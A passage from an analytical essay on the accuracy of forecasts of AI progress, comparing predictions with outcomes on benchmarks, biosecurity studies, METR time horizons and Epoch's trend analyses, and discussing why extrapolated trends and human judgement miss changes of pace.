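| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
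| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because half the results should beat its median forecast. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Four questions is a small sample, but the experts gave fast progress a higher probability than the superforecasters did on all four.

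Some of the superforecasters' errors on the MATH benchmark came from missing recent news. In the tournament's first stage, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, with six problems that require written proofs. OpenAI announced a gold-level result in July 2025, and Google reported one too. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the model worked on that year's problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

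In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive, forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at one of the next four International Mathematical Olympiads. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano thought a bronze or silver was much more likely, at perhaps 20%, and gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

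Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold should double the weight of his view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the weight would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1, the ratio of the 92% and 84% probabilities they had given that outcome. One commenter initially doubted that OpenAI's unreleased model met the terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

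The outcome favours Yudkowsky, though he too thought gold was unlikely when he gave his probability. Christiano had said in advance that the result would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He argued that continuity is most likely in crowded fields.

The probability on a play-money market was higher than either man's. It stood at 58% in early 2022 until one trader, who thought that was far too high, pushed it down to 40%. A price that one person can move by 18 points is weak evidence of what a crowd believes, even when it turns out to be closer to the truth.

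### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasters have underestimated AI on a written test of virology and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The first result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants predicted when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems with virus experiments.

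The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median forecast for when AI would match the top human team was after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, so the forecast was at least five years too late. The question may have been difficult partly because the researchers tested the human teams only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess both how well the teams would do and how fast AI would improve.

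The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. AI had already reached that level when they still expected to have years to prepare for it.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, then gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It supplied the materials but few instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

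For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict novices' success rates in a wet lab study before the results were known. The forecasters' median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four people, compared with about 21 if the forecast had been right).

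This time the specialists' forecasts were the least accurate. The median virologist expected a success rate of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, but the order was the opposite of that on AI benchmarks. Active Site's researchers had also been optimistic, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they planned the size of the trial, as they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They also found that AI helped novices progress through individual steps but did not increase the number who finished all three tasks.

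A forecaster could have been wrong about both studies without holding inconsistent beliefs, because answering questions about failed experiments is different from getting cells to grow. o3's performance on the questions did not lead to much success for novices trying to grow cells.

### One-year forecasts

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and they were unusually concerned about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

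The forecasters' median predictions on benchmarks were good overall. On RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they expected a score of 1.1, and the best reported result was 1.13. On FrontierMath they expected 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The RE-Bench match is less exact than it looks, because the 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested.

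The forecasts were too low by 20 points on Cybench, a collection of professional cybersecurity challenges (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were also too low by almost 13 points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it wrote that before a correction raised the result from 66.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, forecasters expected 88%, but the best score was 80.9%.

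Respondents to AI Digest's survey had an advantage over forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and many respondents could start from the new score. But AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after opening the survey, so some early respondents saw older numbers.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about calibration, and a rating depends on the company's judgement as well as on what its models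 can do.

Respondents' worst underestimate was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date. Epoch calculated that even if respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of many respondents' range, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

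Respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch found no significant difference in the accuracy of these one-year forecasts between respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has made one-year forecasts of METR's time horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with nearly eight months of the year left, METR added to its chart an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon almost that long.

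That forecast has not resolved yet, but the record cannot fall, so the median is likely to prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were also low, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

### Forecasts that were too high or unbiased

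*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over coding and then research within about two years. In early 2026, the project graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. For each, it estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast.

Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Counting each of the fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative about the pace of AI progress than equal weighting would imply.

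The forecasters judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, including their description of coding agents as useful but unreliable. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that the gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months.

At the 65% pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. *AI 2027* described one path in detail and gave no range for most of its numbers, so nobody can score its calibration. The people who wrote it also graded it, though they found that their own forecast was too fast. Their result shows that someone who expects rapid progress can overshoot even in a year when AI improves a great deal.

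Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019, with questions about periods from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts had no detectable bias toward fast or slow progress.

Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could have been chance. The seventeen results that most exceeded their forecast distributions were all benchmark scores.

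Many of these benchmark misses were small, unlike the miss with Minerva. For example, the forecasters expected the best system to classify 86.9% of the pictures in ImageNet correctly by January 2022, and the result was 88.3%. None of the top seventeen was more than 8% away from the median forecast. They counted as surprises mostly because the forecasters were so sure that little would change.

Some overestimates were far larger. Metaculus expected graphics chips to deliver almost three times as much performance per dollar in January 2022 as they did. Prices had soared during the pandemic because of supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, so this miss is hardly evidence about AI research. Forecasts about "AI progress" can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

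The forecasts were modestly accurate. About 70% beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. Their average score was well below the average for all comparable Metaculus questions. Having more forecasters on a question did not improve the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with two simple rules, a harder test than comparing them with guessing at even odds. One rule assumed nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

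The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. On climate technology, people expected too much change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The same people were too cautious about language models and too hopeful about these technologies, so a general reluctance to predict change cannot explain their errors on AI.

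### How the choice of questions affects the pattern

The table below puts these exercises side by side. "Too low" means that people expected less progress, or a smaller number, than occurred.

| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Distorted images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
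| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| Biosecurity survey | AI matches top virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low |
| Laboratory trial | Novices with AI who finish core tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
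| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3.4 hours | Nearly reached by 8 May | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027* | Pace of progress in 2025 | 100% | About 65% | Too high |
| Metaculus tournament | 69 questions of several kinds | Varied | Varied | No overall bias |

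Forecasters clearly tended to underestimate AI on benchmark questions, but the questions about computing hardware, research papers and novices in laboratories could suggest that they overestimated it. The revenue forecasts contradict a general rule that AI improves faster than expected on tests and slower than expected in the world.

The design of benchmark questions also makes underestimates more likely than overestimates. Most questions are about the best score so far, which cannot fall, so a forecaster who expects no change can be right or too low but never too high. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks that current systems mostly fail, which leaves a lot of room for upward surprises and almost none for downward ones. The MATH forecasters knew all of this and could have widened their distributions, so it does not excuse them.

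Several of the misses reflect the same error. MATH and MMLU appeared in both of Steinhardt's rounds and in the Persuasion Tournament, and the Olympiad also tests mathematics. A forecaster who did not foresee how quickly language models would learn to reason through mathematical problems would have done badly on most of these questions.

Timing adds to the imbalance. Suppose one person says AI will not pass some test before 2030 and another says it will. If AI passes in 2026, the first person is wrong immediately, but if progress is slow, the second can't be shown to be wrong until 2030. The virology forecast failed early in this way. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisited Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 five months before the year was over because one already looked too cautious.

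Early results will contain too many underestimates, even if the forecasters are unbiased. The Persuasion Tournament had 134 questions still open after its first 38 were scored. One of these is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

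## Why extrapolated trends miss a change of pace

If AI starts improving faster, a forecaster who extends the past trend will forecast too low until her fitted line catches up with the data. This can take years, because at first nearly all her data come from before the change.

Suppose a forecaster measures something every six months for six years and finds that it doubles each time. On a logarithmic scale, her measurements lie on a straight line. Then the pace doubles, so the quantity grows fourfold every six months. A year later, the slope of the line that best fits all her data has risen by only 7%. After two years it has risen by 17%, while the true rate has risen by 100%. The line is now a factor of four below her latest measurement. If she extends it two more years and the faster pace continues, her forecast will be about forty times too low.

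With data this tidy, she would see the bend by eye. Real measurements scatter, so one high result could be noise, a level shift or the first point on a steeper line, and each implies a different forecast. She could fit only the newest points, but with the same amount of scatter, the slope of a line through four points is about six times as uncertain as the slope through the original thirteen. How quickly she should switch to a new trend also depends on how likely she thought a break was beforehand.

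Fitting a curve that bends is not much safer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation does not fit its data with a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off, because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. With a curve that bends upwards, small differences in the data can also move the forecast dates by years.

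### Cotra's forecast for 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, considered both rates when she made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Within two months, she explained why those forecasts were already too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence.

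Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours. Cotra's rule of thumb was two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours by the end of 2026. The original paper's doubling time of 212 days gives about 16 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the pace had increased, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She later calculated the forecasts that shorter stretches of data would have given.

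| Data used | Doubling time | Five-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Both of the faster trends end above Cotra's 80th percentile. If she had given the trend since 2024 an even chance of continuing, with 43 hours as its midpoint, she would have put about a quarter of her probability above 43 hours. She put only about a fifth above 40. Cotra agrees that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher, and thinks she should have used only the previous year's data. She also counted growth from January, though Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November, so her forecast left out another month of growth.

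When she scored her forecasts for 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, so she did not always underestimate AI.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the new model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours and later corrected this to about 12, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Five weeks into the year, Opus 4.6 had reached half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year.

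Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and looked at the individual results. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. The results were imperfect, but these projects would take a person weeks or months. By March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

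Although 100 hours is four times Cotra's January median, it does not require any further acceleration. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every 107 days, which is almost exactly the pace of 2025. Cotra had mostly changed which past period she extrapolated from and where she started.

Cotra also thought the time-horizon measure itself might start to behave differently. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by planning the work and passing the pieces to other agents. A modest improvement could then produce a threshold effect, in which the agent's horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will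 fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of her METR colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead, because that time should grow more slowly as projects get bigger.

### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 was a jump

In January METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, and in March it estimated Opus 4.6's at 719 minutes. That is 2.25 times as long, or about 1.17 doublings, for models released 73 days apart. How large this jump is relative to the trend depends on the usual doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates of that time, each using data from a different start date.

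| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Usual progress in the step | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 229 days | 156 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 153 days | 80 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 104 days | 31 days |

Opus 4.6 arrived about five months earlier than the long-run trend predicted, but only one month earlier than the trend since 2024 predicted. A one-month gap is little more than the irregular timing of releases could produce. The model would therefore have looked like a jump to a forecaster still using the long-run trend, but fairly ordinary to one who believed the pace had already changed.

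The two measurements are also not quite comparable, because the figure for Opus 4.5 predates METR's 3 March correction of an error in how it fitted its curves. With a corrected value of about 4.9 hours, the step becomes 1.29 doublings. The jump is then about 180 days on the long-run trend and 42 days on the trend since 2024, although METR also calculated those trends before the correction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so the error had made progress look slightly faster than it was.

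The choice of tasks matters more. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but about 15% are public. When METR left out the public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, while Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the fall came from RE-Bench, which contributes just five tasks to the suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

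Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. But using only the private tasks would also have been reasonable. In that case, if Opus 4.5's horizon stayed near 4.9 hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be only 0.55 doublings, or 49 days of progress at the rate since 2024. The two models were released 73 days apart, so Opus 4.6 would have been slightly behind that trend.

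The confidence intervals for the two models overlap widely, since Opus 4.5's ran from 2.8 to about 12 hours. This overlap overstates the doubt about which model is better, because the intervals allow for a completely different selection of tasks, while both models attempted much the same ones. The wide intervals are still a good reason not to infer a change of pace from a few months of data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out fifteen months apart and the later one was obviously more capable. A main developer of the measure complained in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

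Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Opus 4.6 slightly above trend on the 50% horizon but on trend or slightly below it on the 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and looked about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were luck and an unusually large training run. A large run brings future progress forward, but the developer cannot keep increasing its spending at that rate, so capabilities would jump once and then return to the earlier rate of progress. If Mythos had instead learned general skills for long tasks, or if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, the faster pace should continue.

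Todd suggested testing whether Mythos was as far ahead as the internal index implied. If it was, its 80% horizon should be around six hours. METR estimated about three hours for an early version. This was still more than double Opus 4.6's horizon, so the estimate counts against the largest jump Todd considered but does not rule out a smaller one.

### Epoch's search for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a change of pace more systematically. It compares eight ways of drawing the trend on each of four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest trend is a single straight line. Another has separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. A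 third allows one bend wherever it best fits the data, and the other five are curves that steepen over time. The steepest is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, predicted the later results, then added one more result and repeated this. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff date. It also checked how easily the ranking changed when it left out individual results.

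Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. A forecast that extended the older line would therefore have been too low from the start, and the gap would have grown each month. The conclusion held when Epoch selected the models in different ways and when it accounted for the increasing rate of releases.

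However, several of the steepening curves did about as well on any one of these measures. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about how fast it is now or whether it is still speeding up. Two straight lines can give nearly the same forecast as a hyperbola for the next six months but a very different one for 2030.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards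 successful attempts, because computers can check the answers. Progress in law or management may not have sped up in the same way.

Epoch's method only partly reproduces a forecaster's position. At each step, Epoch fitted the curves only to earlier results, but its researchers already knew that reasoning models had turned out to be important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. For the mathematics index, Epoch's tests also begin only in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. These tests show which curve predicts best once the change is under way, so they cannot show that anyone could have predicted the change.

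The cause is also less certain than the good fit suggests. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and longer written reasoning within a few months of one another, and Epoch cannot separate their effects. Todd notes that Epoch had previously dated the faster trend in the ECI to early 2024, before the release of o1-preview. The cause affects how far forecasters should extend the new line. If the speed-up came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, it should fade once that training takes up most of the computing budget. AI would keep its gains but improve at about the old rate, and forecasters who had adopted the new line would start to overestimate progress.

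### Percentage scores

Percentage scores are harder to extrapolate because they can follow an S-curve even when ability improves steadily. Suppose the yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who adds the last year's gain to the 12% will predict 19% and be too low. If she does the same at 73%, she will predict 96% and be too high.

A common remedy is to convert each score *p* to the logarithm of its odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which turns this S-curve into a straight line. Epoch AI built its mathematics and WeirdML indices on a similar principle. Its model of the mathematics results estimates three things:

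chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability has no upper limit, so the index can keep rising as long as some questions remain hard.

The S-curve does not account for the largest forecasting errors. In Steinhardt's contest, the first gain on MATH was nearly four times what the forecasters had expected, even when measured in log-odds.

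The choice of scale can decide whether two tests seem to measure the same thing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro were harder by a fixed amount, gains on the two tests should be equal. The gain on MMLU-Pro was 0.98 times the gain on MMLU in log-odds, 1.31 times in raw percentages, and 1.98 times in logarithms of the scores. Log-odds suit percentages better, but with only six systems, the comparison would probably have missed a moderate difference between the gains even on that scale.

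### Emergent abilities

Researchers have also debated whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no trend to extend.

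Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule could make gradual improvement look like a sudden rise. If a sum has a five-digit answer and every digit must be right, raising the accuracy per digit from 60% to 95% raises the success rate from about 8% to 77%. When the three researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden rise became fairly smooth.

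A model's score can jump abruptly without an abrupt change inside the model. The abrupt score still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from four correct digits out of five. A forecaster can use a score that gives partial credit to see that success is getting closer, but only if she chose the right one in advance.

Later evidence suggests that scoring rules do not fully explain sudden jumps. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training, rather than by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold, even with scoring rules that gave partial credit. If this pattern holds, a developer could still forecast prediction error from a smooth trend, but would also need to know the threshold for each ability.

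### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but any given set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. METR's longest tasks take a person less than 30 hours. METR introduced its current suite at the end of January 2026, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

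Such a ceiling can hide a jump in capability. A rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 16 would be less than half a doubling, which is slow for two months compared with the recent rate. Todd estimated from other results that Mythos might reach about 40 hours, a substantial jump of 1.7 doublings. METR could say only that the horizon was likely at least 16 hours, which is compatible with either figure.

The estimates become fragile even before models reach the ceiling. METR's curve for each model is:

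chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. With more very long tasks, the results on those tasks would have kept that end of the curve from shifting.

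The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. People have timed only five of the 31, and METR estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

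Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty, but only temporarily. The new suite lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but for the next Opus model, Opus 4.6, it was 5.5 times. Cotra regards this widening as an advantage of the measure because it makes the uncertainty visible. On an ordinary benchmark, the interval narrows as scores approach 100%, even though the test can no longer distinguish a good system from a much better one.

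The middle of the range was not well covered either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's data took between one and four hours, which is where the leading models' horizons were during 2025. A developer that happened to improve at a few of the subjects those tasks covered could have moved the whole trend.

### The effect of changing the test

Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to measure further progress but interrupts the series. When METR introduced its new suite, it re-estimated 14 models, which made recent progress look faster.

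| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend across these models steeper. The trend from 2019 did not change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The speed-up was also visible with the old tasks, so the new ones only made it look larger.

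Costa examined the same change for seven systems measured on both suites. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake part of the effect of changing tests for a change of pace. Seven systems are too few for a precise adjustment, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 systems measured on both suites.

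### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data up to 12 August 2026. He concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong additional assumptions, and instead published an audit explaining why. His sample contains 62 systems, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and 27 are closed.

The audit's main finding is that few systems have the public data needed to relate capability to training computation. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training computation and a METR 50% horizon. Computation figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. The gaps are concentrated among the recent, closed systems that forecasters most want to understand. A line through the seven complete cases could therefore look smooth but provide little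 information about the newest models.

None of the open-weight systems had a horizon in Costa's data, partly because he used only METR's current suite. METR had tested several open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, on the older suite. Adding those results would increase the number of complete cases but would also mix two versions of the test.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR. These don't seem like 52 separate findings, because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems and calculates both from the same attempts at the same tasks. An error like the one METR corrected in March can affect all 52 results at once. To check METR's trend, another organisation would have to measure many of the same systems over several years with its own tasks.

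The audit is a preprint by one researcher, and its sample is a selection of notable systems, so its percentages describe that selection rather than all AI research. Its criticism also applies more to some forecasts than others. Cotra's biological anchors and the AI Futures Model both make capability depend on effective compute, so they rely heavily on the missing computation figures. Extrapolating METR's horizon by date does not require those figures, and Costa accepts that forecasts based on release dates can still be useful. He asks forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they joined it to earlier versions, and how well the same method would have predicted past results.

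## Why people revise too little, and sometimes too much

Even with perfect data, people can misjudge how fast something is growing or how much a new result should change their minds. Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, mostly with number series, coloured balls and playing cards, because these tasks have a correct answer. People revise too little in some of these experiments and too much in others. None of the experiments tested AI forecasters, so how well the findings apply to AI depends largely on the reasons forecasters gave for their predictions.

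### Exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index for five years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate its value in the tenth year. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the tenth should be about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave estimates below half that figure.

People extend such a series by multiplying, but by far too little. If each value is e^*b* times the last, they continue as if it were about e^(β*b*). Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that β is typically below 0.2. At 0.2, someone would multiply the pollution index by only 1.22 each year and reach about 400 in the tenth. Showing people a longer series did not help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar,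 1977), the error was much smaller when the quantities were falling, and about a quarter of the people who saw them as numbers answered correctly.

People are also largely unaware of the bias. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The study also distinguishes misunderstandings of how growth works from arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator can fix. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed in 2009 that households more prone to the bias borrow more and save less.

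Growth bias explains little about the AI forecasts, however. Ajeya Cotra assumed two doublings a year when she forecast METR's time horizon for 2026, so she compounded correctly but chose too slow a rate. The crowd's 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark also curved upwards, growing by about half to two-thirds each year. People who judge AI progress by impression may well have growth bias, but that is an inference from the experiments.

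### Conservatism, anchors and narrow intervals

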